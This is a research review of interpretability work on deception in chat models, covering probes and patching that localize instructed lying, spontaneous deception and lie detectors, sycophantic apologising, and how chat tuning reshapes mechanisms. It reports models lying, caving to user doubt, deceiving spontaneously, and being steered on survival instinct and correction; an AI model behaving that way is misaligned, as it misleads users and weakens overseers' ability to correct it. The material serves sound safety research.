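Even the 70B model failed to follow one of the instructions, which was to answer "True" when a statement was false and "False" when it was true, with no mention of lying. The model still judged 81% to 91% of the scientific facts correctly. If it had complied, the researchers could have checked whether lying involves anything that swapping two labels does not.

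### Where honest and lying runs diverge

Campbell and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each attention head's output, at the last position before the answer, to predict whether the statement was true. They then tested probes trained on honest runs on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracy reaching about 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many scored far below chance, down to 10%, and the honest and lying probes had nearly opposite weights.

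A probe that is right 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question is still informative, because reversing its predictions would make it right 90% of the time. The later layers therefore still separate true statements from false ones, but the probe labels most true statements false and most false ones true. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate around layers 19 to 23.

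The reversal has a less interesting explanation too. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 in an honest run and −1 in a lying run. If the model follows its instructions, its answer is

$$a = s\,t$$

with 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". In honest runs $a = t$, so a probe trained there could learn to read the truth of the statement or the coming answer, and its accuracy would be the same. In lying runs $a = -t$, so a probe that had learned to read the answer would be wrong about the truth nearly every time. Any layer that represents the coming answer would produce this reversal. The early layers are more informative, since a probe that works in both kinds of run must be reading something other than the answer.

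The attention layers before layer 40 contribute little or nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so layers 19 to 23 must act through later ones. Layers 45 to 75 make most of the direct contribution. The researchers also erased the linearly readable information about truth from five layers at a time, over the last 15 positions. Accuracy changed most when they erased it from layers 19 to 23 or 25 to 29. The abstract of the workshop version of *Localizing Lying in Llama* counts this as a third independent method that picks out the same five layers. But erasing information about truth could disrupt an honest answer as well as a lie, so this result suggests where the model uses the information, not where it turns a true answer into a false one.

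In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied similar statements in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SAE features differed most between honest and lying prompts at around layers 10 to 15 of 32. A linear probe could predict the model's instructed answer under honest, neutral and lying prompts. They take this to suggest that the model preserves the fact and that later layers select the opposite word, but note that probes can't prove it. The evidence is even weaker than this caveat implies, because they trained a separate probe for each kind of prompt. Each probe could learn its own sign, so it would predict the answer equally well whether it detected the truth or the answer itself.

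Long and colleagues also say that all the models they tested readily reverse their answers when asked to deceive, but their results vary widely between models. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, while the 70B version's fell only from 98% to 60% and Mistral 7B's from 96% to 92%. Campbell and colleagues' difficulty with prompts was therefore not unique to Llama 2.

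### Patching honest activations into a lying run

To test whether particular layers matter for lying, Campbell and colleagues saved the outputs of the attention heads in an honest run and copied them into a lying run on the same statement. They did this for five consecutive layers at a time, at the last 25 token positions. Copying the outputs from layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%.

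These five layers contain 320 heads. To find out which ones mattered, the researchers left out each head in turn, patched the other 319, and checked whether accuracy fell on 50 scientific facts. It fell for 46 heads, which are 14% of the heads in these layers and 0.9% of those in the whole model. Patching only these 46 raised accuracy on the full set of facts to 83%, compared with 64% for patching all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads make the correct answer less likely.

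With 50 examples, each changed answer is worth two percentage points, so a head could join the list by changing a single answer, perhaps on a statement for which "True" and "False" were already almost equally likely. The search would have missed any heads that shifted the probabilities on many statements without changing an answer, as well as heads whose effect other heads could replace. Measuring the difference between the "True" and "False" logits would have given a finer ranking.

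A fairer test of the 46 heads is how well they work on other statements and prompts. Campbell and colleagues report accuracies, from which the normalised patching effect follows:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{acc}_{\text{lying}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{honest}} - \text{acc}_{\text{lying}}}$$

For the lying prompt that they used to select the heads, the results for scientific facts and inventions are

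$$\text{Facts: } \frac{83.0 - 4.4}{96.2 - 4.4} = 0.86, \qquad \text{Inventions: } \frac{40.2 - 19.7}{81.1 - 19.7} = 0.33$$

The other four topics fall between these, from 62% for chemical elements to 81% for cities. The figure for facts is probably a little too favourable, because the 50 examples came from that topic. On inventions, the patched model was right 40.2% of the time, still worse than guessing. A score near 50% would also be hard to interpret, since a model that answered "False" to everything would get about half the statements right.

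The recovered share also depends on the wording of the prompt. The table covers four instructions to lie, with two ways of starting the answer: "Oh that's an easy one!" and "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions".

| Instruction | Facts, "easy one" | Inventions, "easy one" | Facts, "sure thing" | Inventions, "sure thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceitful AI (used to select the heads) | 86% | 33% | 72% | 40% |
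| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | 44% | 34% | 73% | 43% |
| Answer "in a deceptive manner" | 91% | 71% | 100% | 93% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | 91% | 58% | 99% | 95% |

Patching was weakest for the "inaccurate" instruction with the "easy one" opening. On companies, it raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 29.5%. At the other extreme, it restored honest performance almost completely for "lying" and "deceptive" with the "sure thing" opening, although the researchers had selected the heads with neither the same instruction nor the same opening. This is good evidence that the choice of heads was not just luck on 50 examples. Patching 46 random heads from the same layers would show how much the choice added. (The two "sure thing" shares in the first row are less certain than the rest. For the honest prompt with that opening, the paper lists an accuracy on facts of 93.1% beside the "deceitful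 AI" instruction and 99.4% beside the others, and on inventions 66.9% and 93.7%. With the higher figures, the shares would be 67% and 26% instead of 72% and 40%.)

Campbell and colleagues also copied the 46 heads' outputs from a lying run into an honest one. With the instruction they had used to select the heads, accuracy on facts fell from 96.2% to 19.5%. With the instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner", it fell only to 71.1%, and accuracy on companies fell only from 98.4% to 95.3%. Yet under that same instruction, copying the honest activations into the lying run had raised accuracy on companies from 2.3% to 97.7%. For that prompt, the heads are sufficient to restore the honest answer but not necessary for it, as expected if other components can supply the same information.

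The number of positions matters as well. These are the results for scientific facts with the original pair of prompts:

| Positions patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |
| Last 30 | 83.0% |

The probes and the patches identify the same layers, but the probes read only the last position, where patching the heads has almost no effect. Most of the patches' effect comes from earlier positions. The largest gain comes from extending the patch from the last 10 positions to the last 15. The words that start the answer take up roughly a dozen tokens, so the added positions are probably around the point where the user's message ends and the answer begins.

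*Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports a similar concentration in 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In its patching experiments, a small set of layers and heads was causally responsible for lying.

### Do the heads carry an intention to deceive?

Patching finds what differs between two runs. These runs have different system prompts, give the model different roles and end in opposite answers, so the 46 heads might carry information about any of these differences.

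The activations copied from the honest run might carry the answer rather than an instruction to be honest. Both runs judge the same statement, so copying the activations could give the lying model the correct answer without making it any more honest. A researcher could test this by taking activations from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value and patching only the positions after the statement. If the heads carry an instruction to be honest, the patched model should now judge its own statement correctly, but if they carry the answer, it should continue to get its own statement wrong. Campbell and colleagues report no such test.

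Even if the heads carry an instruction, it may not be an instruction to deceive. Glover objects in *Caught and Corrected*, a newsletter post about steering models towards honesty, that this kind of contrast may capture obedience to the word "lie" rather than deception itself. Llama 2-Chat was also trained to keep to a role, so a model described as a deceitful AI may only be playing the part.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show that behavior can look deceptive without being deceit. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit the trade. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the fact, but the concealment happens by chance, not because of its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov reserves the word "deceit" for misrepresenting what the system knows, with the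 intent to mislead someone and achieve some objective.

One of his tests is whether the model's preference for a false answer depends on the advantage it brings. A model that made the trade gains something by denying it, while a model that made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If the model prefers only the useful falsehood, the advantage probably contributes to its choice. The true-or-false experiment has no such comparison, because the model is told to answer everything wrongly and gains nothing by doing so.

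Campbell and colleagues recognise much of this. They write that the reversal in the probes could reflect truth, intent, the answer tokens or some abstraction that people can't interpret. In the full paper they use the term "instructed dishonesty", which fits the evidence better than the workshop abstract's "intentional dishonesty". They located a set of heads that carries enough of the difference between an honest run and a lying one to change the answer for many pairs of prompts.

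### Withholding a forbidden word

A model can also give a false answer when told to be truthful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama 2 chat models to complete a sentence truthfully with a single word, but forbade one word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the model can still answer correctly when "Florida" is forbidden, but forbidding "California" makes the two instructions conflict, and the model often gives a wrong answer.

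They built 2,634 such prompts from a collection of facts. They kept those where the 7B model gave the right answer a probability above 50% when a different word was forbidden, and where forbidding the right answer lowered its odds at least a hundredfold. On average, the odds fell by a factor of more than 1,000.

To find out what lowers the odds, the researchers used the fact that the final vector is a sum, with 1,057 terms in the 7B. They took the sum from a run in which the correct answer was allowed, replaced one term with its value from a run in which it was forbidden, and measured the change:

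$$\text{effect}_i = LO\Big(r_i^{\text{forbidden}} + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j^{\text{allowed}}\Big) - LO\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{allowed}}\Big), \qquad LO = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $r_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ at the last position, and $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The log odds $LO$ remain sensitive to changes in $p$ when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. An increase from 99% to 99.9999% is less than one percentage point, but it adds about 4 to the log odds.

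Wang and colleagues ranked the components by their average effect, then replaced them together, starting with the strongest. Replacing the top 35 suppressed the correct answer as much as replacing all 1,057.

| Chat model | Components in the sum | Components that match the full effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,057 | 35 | 3.3% |
| 13B | 1,641 | 36 | 2.2% |
| 70B | 5,201 | 34 | 0.7% |

These counts may leave out some components that suppress the forbidden word, because other components raise its odds. Suppose all the suppressing components together lower the log odds by 5 and the opposing ones raise them by 2, for a net drop of 3. The strongest suppressors can produce that drop without the weaker ones, so 35 components can match the total effect even if others also suppress the word.

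The sum also captures only direct effects, so a component that affects the answer only by controlling where the suppressing heads attend would score zero. The attention layers that Campbell and colleagues identified in the 70B model contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, so this ranking would probably have missed them. The near-constant count across model sizes therefore covers only the last step of the circuit.

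### Mixed and faulty rules

The 35 components in the 7B model are 28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers. Wang and colleagues focused on the heads, examining where each one attends and what it writes. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the heads outside this group.

For what a head writes, they fed the embedding of a token into its value and output matrices and checked how the result changed the score of the same token relative to others. With $R(i \to j)$ for the amount by which token $i$ raises the score of token $j$, the suppression score is

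$$\text{mean}_{\,i \neq j}\big[R(i \to i) - R(i \to j)\big]$$

A negative score means the head tends to lower the probability of whatever it attends to. The ten most important heads averaged −1.22, and the others averaged 0.12.

What a head attends to and what it writes are evidently not enough to predict its importance. Head 9 of layer 18, the most important one, fits the pattern these averages suggest, in which a head attends to the forbidden word and lowers its score. It gives the word 57% of its attention and has a suppression score of −2.5. But head 27 of layer 31, which is also near the top of the list, gives the word only 0.04% of its attention and scores −0.4. Head 13 of layer 19 attends to the word more and suppresses it more strongly than head 27 does, yet it isn't among the 35.

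The suppressing heads also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer than when it isn't, so they must use some information about the model's likely answer as well as the instruction. The researchers showed that head 9 of layer 18 attended fully to the word only after earlier layers had changed both its query and its keys, and that it didn't matter which word was forbidden or where it appeared. They could not work out the complete attention mechanism of any suppressing head.

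The wrong answer seems to be simply the model's next candidate after the heads push down the right answer and its close variants. Suppose that the model's top answers, when the right one is allowed, are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order. When "football" is forbidden, the answer is usually "Tennis". This output is false and contradicts information in the model, but nothing in this process selects "Tennis" in order to mislead anyone.

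Wang and colleagues used the words that certain attention heads favoured to design harmless additions to prompts. These additions made the 7B and 13B models avoid correct answers that nobody had forbidden. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is closer to a set of messy rules of thumb than to a simple algorithm. They argue that if a model does something this simple in such a complicated way, complete explanations of advanced models may be very difficult or even impossible.

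Wang and colleagues also give two reasons why this may be too pessimistic. Llama 2 may just be bad at the task, in which case stronger models might have cleaner mechanisms. Or attention heads and MLP layers may be the wrong units of analysis, making a simple process look complicated. They did not try SAEs or transcoders. Their partial account was still useful, since it led them to failures they would have been unlikely to find by trying prompts at random.

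### Apologising for a correct answer

Chat models also abandon correct answers under mild pressure, one form of what researchers call sycophancy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, asked a question, replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. They tested all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, along with models from the Mistral and Qwen families. (Their tables call the models "Llama-2-7B" and so on, but these are the chat versions.)

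After a correct first answer, Llama 2 13B chat admitted to a mistake 99.9% of the time and changed its answer to a wrong one in 1,941 of 2,393 cases (81%). Size made little difference within the Llama 2 family, with the 7B and 70B changing 79% and 76% of their correct answers.

To find the heads involved, Chen and colleagues used path patching with a second prompt in which the user says "I do think that's right" instead. They replaced one head's output at the last position with its value from the second prompt, kept the outputs of the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the scores for an answer starting with "Apologies" and one starting with "Yes". With $y$ for the logits, their measure was

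$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}$$

Dividing one logit by the sum of the two is an unusual choice. Logits of 12 and 8 give 0.6, but adding 10 to both gives $22/40 = 0.55$ even though the model's output probabilities stay the same. The ranking of the heads may therefore partly reflect changes that have no effect on the answer.

In the 13B chat model, about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Head 35 of layer 31 had the largest, a drop of 5.1%, followed by head 39 of layer 16, with a drop of 3.8%. The 64 highest-ranked heads gave the user's challenge an average of 46% of their attention, compared with 15% for other heads.

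Chen and colleagues then removed the heads one by one, in order of importance, by replacing their outputs with averages from the second kind of prompt. The 13B's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%. Its accuracy had been 49% before the challenge and 30% after it. Removing the heads raised the accuracy after the challenge to 44% according to the text, or 40% according to a figure caption. The heads strongly affect the apology, and removing them also preserves many of the correct answers.

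Whether these heads are special is less clear. The researchers also trained the 13B model to stand by its correct answers while changing only a few heads. With the 64 top-ranked heads, the share of correct answers that survived the challenge rose from 19% to 87%. With 64 random heads, it rose to 74% on average, about four-fifths of the gain. Training can therefore change the behaviour through many different heads, so its success is weak evidence of which heads originally produced the behaviour. The ablation is better evidence, and removing 64 random heads would be the right comparison for it.

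The heads may also have more to do with apologising than with sycophancy in general. Chen and colleagues also tested the trained 13B model on questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where the user states an opinion before the model picks an answer. It agreed with the user 81.3% of the time, down from 83.5% before training. They see this as a sign that the training generalises, but a drop of about two percentage points suggests that agreeing with an opinion depends largely on something other than these heads.

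### Deception without an instruction

The user's doubt in these tests invited an apology, though nobody told the model to apologise. The most important case for safety is a model that misleads people because of its situation. Luikham (2026) compared such cases with instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each system prompt described a scenario and gave a fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

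For each set, Luikham computed a direction by averaging the difference between deceptive and honest activations while the model wrote its response. At layer 35, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invented information and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The directions therefore share a component but are far from identical, since a cosine of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the squared length of one lies along the other.

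Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. Those trained on spontaneous deception identified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, while the best result for those trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 89%. Probes trained on instructed deception to distinguish between types recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. One explanation Luikham considers is that the labels in the instructed set come straight from the prompt, so a probe can easily rely on features of that setting. This is close to Glover's objection, and it suggests that a detector built from data like Campbell and colleagues' could miss many cases of deception that nobody requested.

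Luikham also changed the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting these directions, and those from instructed lies generally worked better. Subtracting one made 97% of the responses with spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though only a few scenarios had produced fabrications. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes for spontaneous deception were almost useless, with 53% accuracy. The best position for detecting deception was therefore not the best one for changing it, as in Llama 2, where the probes read the last position but patching it alone had little effect.

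This preprint covers only one model and uses scenarios written by another, but related work points to the same problem with detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that lie detectors for Llama 3 models flagged truthful responses as lies far more often when the data differed from the detector's training data.

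A detector can work on both spontaneous and instructed deception even if the two have different mechanisms. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a detector can catch a lie using only the correct answer to the question, and that models that deceive strategically still tend to write out their plans. Successful detection is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single deception feature.

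Some evidence suggests that a model's preference for a misleading answer can depend on how the answer would affect someone else. Shkolnikov tested models from two open-weight families in guessing games and simulated stock trades. In some cases, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would make it deceptive. In others, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred the misleading answer. Even then, he argues, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data, so the result would not show that the model had developed its own aim to deceive.

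## What does chat tuning change inside the model?

Campbell and colleagues found the lying heads, and Chen and colleagues found the apologising heads, in models that Meta had already tuned for chat. Their experiments don't show whether the base models had the same heads or whether tuning created them.

Chat tuning might reuse the mechanisms a base model learned in pretraining and change how strongly each one acts, or it might build mechanisms the base model lacks. If it reuses them, a circuit found in the base model should still work after tuning, and activations copied from one model should still work in the other. If it builds new ones, the tuned model should depend on components that do nothing comparable in the base model.

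Meta's chat tuning used far less data than pretraining, which suggests that the chat models reuse mechanisms from the base models. But a small amount of training can change a network in important ways, so researchers have to compare the base and chat models directly.

### Heads that copy from a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned models by looking for attention heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. Their test hides one sentence (the needle) at a random place in unrelated text and asks the model about it. In their example, the needle is a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in a particular park.

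A head gets credit for a needle token if, when the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1, which was true of 3% to 6% of the heads in each model. In a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained further to read 80,000 tokens, 12 heads were active in every test. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this score.

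The score is based only on where a head attends and what the model writes, so Wu and colleagues also switched heads off. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's result on the needle test below 50, while switching off random heads lowered results much less. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the same attention sink that dormant heads use.

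Across all heads, the scores of a base model and its descendants correlated above 0.8, while those of unrelated families correlated below 0.1. However, the base and chat pairs were Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B only with long-context versions, so applying the result to Llama 2-Chat is an extrapolation.

Such a correlation depends mainly on the few heads with high scores, because most heads score close to zero. It shows that the strongest retrieval heads stay the same, but weaker ones could have changed. Base models can also already copy from a text, and there is little reason to expect chat tuning to alter this. The result is therefore good evidence that tuning preserves an existing skill, but it provides little evidence about where new behaviour such as apologising comes from.

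### One circuit before and after tuning

A stronger test needs a skill that improves with tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found one in the older LLaMA 1 7B and three models fine-tuned from it. The task was to track objects in seven boxes. Given "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on, followed by "Box F contains the", the model should answer "apple".

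Path patching in LLaMA 1 produced a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. At the earlier mention of Box F, heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads use this to detect where the right object is in the list.
3. At the last token, heads bring in that position.
4. Other heads at the last token use the position to find "apple" and copy it into the answer.

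The middle two groups of heads carry the object's position in the list rather than its name. When Prakash and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt about a different position, the model tended to output the object at that position.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the tuned models by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and leaving every MLP layer intact. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

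| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit of 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Vicuna is the closest to a chat model, but its training barely changed the skill. Like the retrieval heads, it shows only that tuning can leave a mechanism unchanged. The models trained on arithmetic are more informative. In one of them, Goat, the circuit from LLaMA 1 scored 73%, higher than the full LLaMA 1 model, so the same heads perform the task better after tuning.

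The original 72 heads do only part of the work in the two arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in those models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones. They may have been doing this work in LLaMA 1 too weakly for the search to find, or they may have learned it during tuning. Measuring what they contribute in LLaMA 1 would help show which explanation is right.

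Prakash and colleagues also ran LLaMA 1 and Goat on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of certain heads in LLaMA 1 with Goat's. Using Goat's outputs for the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA 1's accuracy to Goat's level, and using them for the heads that carry the position also improved it. They conclude that tuning improved these two steps in particular.

The experiment does not show which heads tuning improved. The heads that fetch the object come last in the circuit, so their outputs in Goat already reflect any earlier improvements. Copying those outputs into LLaMA 1 would transfer the right answer even if tuning had changed only the earlier heads. The result does show that LLaMA 1's later layers can use Goat's activations, which would be surprising if tuning had replaced the mechanism. Researchers could run the same test between Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

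### How preference training reduces toxicity

Tracking boxes is an ability that tuning improved by accident. Meta's tuning was meant to change what the model is willing to write, and toxic language is a simpler case of this. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in GPT-2 medium and the Llama 2 7B base model. (The first version of the paper, from January 2024, covers only GPT-2.)

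They trained both models themselves, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Unlike Meta's method, DPO needs no reward model. For a prompt $w$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid w)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected text. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs by continuing Wikipedia sentences in an ordinary way and in a toxic way. The resulting Llama 2 model is therefore different from Llama 2-Chat.

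To find components that promote toxicity, they trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for MLP neurons whose output weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Many of these weights mapped to insults and swear words when passed through the output layer. DPO barely changed any weights in the two models, including those of these neurons, but it made the neurons less active.

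The reason differed between the models. In GPT-2, DPO made many tiny changes to neurons in earlier layers. Together these changes shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues did not see this pattern in Llama 2. There, each neuron's activity is the product of two projections of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate:

$$m_i = \text{gate}(w_{1,i} \cdot x)\,(w_{2,i} \cdot x)$$

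In Llama 2, the main toxic neurons became less active because both factors fell. The cause of that fall is still unknown. A small change in either $x$ or the weights could lower the gate, since both enter the formula.

Lee and colleagues then tried to undo the training by making a few of these neurons more active. An automated classifier scored the models' continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

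| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 0.138 |
| After DPO, toxic neurons made more active | 0.458 | 0.217 or 0.244 |

In GPT-2, they multiplied the input weights of seven neurons by ten, and toxicity returned to its original level. In Llama 2, fixing as few as eight gates at 1 gave 0.217, and multiplying the other projection by three gave 0.244. These changes undid

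$$\frac{0.217 - 0.138}{0.359 - 0.138} = 36\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.244 - 0.138}{0.359 - 0.138} = 48\%$$

of the reduction. The abstract says that the method returns both models to their toxic behaviour, which is accurate for GPT-2 but overstated for Llama 2.

Even the full return of toxicity in GPT-2 doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by making toxic neurons less active. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by ten may make it much more active than it was originally, and would probably make a model more toxic even without DPO. A more direct test sets the toxic neurons in the original model to their activity after DPO and changes nothing else. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) did this for the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe and for a smaller, more interpretable set. The patches accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. *Ablation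 is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed 31.8% to deactivating toxic neurons and also found that DPO made neurons that counteract toxicity more active.

A short list of "toxic neurons" therefore explains only a minority of the training's effect, and the rest probably comes from small changes to many components. This still fits the reuse hypothesis, because the toxic neurons and those that oppose them seem to exist before the training. It also means that a safety-tuned model can keep the mechanisms for producing what it was trained to avoid.

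### Steering with paired answers

If tuning changes how strongly a model uses existing features, researchers might get similar effects by strengthening those features directly. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried this with seven behaviours in the 7B and 13B chat models. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky and colleagues.)

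Their method starts with multiple-choice questions where one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, a question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and answer B is "No, I don't consent to this change". The researchers run each question twice, once ending in each letter, and save the residual-stream vector at the letter. With $a_L$ for the vector at layer $L$, $p$ for the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ for the letters that match and oppose the behaviour, the steering vector is

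$$v_L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\big]$$

The vector $v_L$ is a difference of means, as in Marks and Tegmark's truth probe. When the model answers a new question, the researchers add a multiple of $v_L$ to the residual stream at one layer, for every position after the user's prompt. A negative multiple should suppress the behaviour.

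The two runs differ only in the letter, which removes most differences in wording but introduces one of its own. Suppose the activations for "A" and "B" differ by $\ell$, whatever the question. If "A" matches the behaviour in a share $q$ of the questions, the average is

$$v = \bar{b} + (2q - 1)\,\ell$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the part due to the behaviour. The letter cancels only at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.6$, a fifth of $\ell$ remains, and the vector would also push the model towards answering "A".

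The vectors worked best at layer 13 in the 7B chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B. Activations for answers with and without the behaviour begin to separate about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7B, they separate suddenly at layer 10. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, but its effect fell steeply from about layer 17. That is close to the network's midpoint, where Dumas and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues found changes in the same architecture.

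The table shows the effects of subtracting or adding each vector once at layer 13. The 13B figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, over 50 new multiple-choice questions. The 7B figures are GPT-4's ratings of written answers. (The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1.)

| Behaviour | 13B: subtracted | 13B: unchanged | 13B: added | 7B: subtracted | 7B: unchanged | 7B: added |
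|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Inventing facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
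| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Most of the vectors move behaviour in the intended direction, and several have large effects. But at this strength, the figures don't support Panickssery and colleagues' report of success for all seven behaviours. Adding the sycophancy vector made the 13B model slightly less sycophantic. In written answers from the 7B model, the refusal vector had almost no effect, and subtracting the coordination vector raised the score. Larger multiples of the vectors might have clearer effects, but they also made the text worse.

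The side effects of steering may also be larger than Panickssery and colleagues suggest. They gave the 13B chat model 570 two-option general-knowledge questions. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. But guessing would give 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The fall occurred when they subtracted the vector for inventing facts, which should have helped if it had any effect.

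Research on refusals, including *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), also treats refusal as a behaviour that researchers can strengthen or weaken by changing the model's internals.

### Do base and chat models share these directions?

Panickssery and colleagues also computed vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model, which gives the most direct comparison of Llama 2 before and after Meta's chat tuning. The cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors generally fell from the early layers to the late ones, but rose to a peak between layers 7 and 15. The researchers suggest that RLHF changed these layers less than others. The base vectors also changed the chat model's behaviour substantially, most of all when added between layers 10 and 15.

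A direction from the base model could steer the chat model only if the chat model's later layers still responded to it. This supports the idea that the Llama 2 chat models reuse representations from the base models. But the base model doesn't need to have the behaviour itself. The questions spell out both answers, so it only has to represent the difference between consenting to a change and declining it. Meta's tuning could have left that representation in place while changing when the model acts on it. Part of the similarity between the two models' directions could also come from the answer letters "A" and "B" if their contributions don't cancel exactly, because both models presumably represent the letters in similar ways.

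Another result from the same paper suggests that training does more than add a vector. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B chat model on the same multiple-choice questions. After training against the survival instinct, the model's written answers scored 0.00 with or without the survival vector. Before the training, adding the vector had raised the score from 4.75 to 5.66. Training towards sycophancy lowered the sycophancy of written answers from 0.58 to 0.00, whereas adding the sycophancy vector had raised it to 1.26. Averages of exactly zero over 50 answers are suspicious, and one possible cause is that training on single letters changed the form of the answers. Whatever the cause, the two methods affected the network differently.

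### When steering fails

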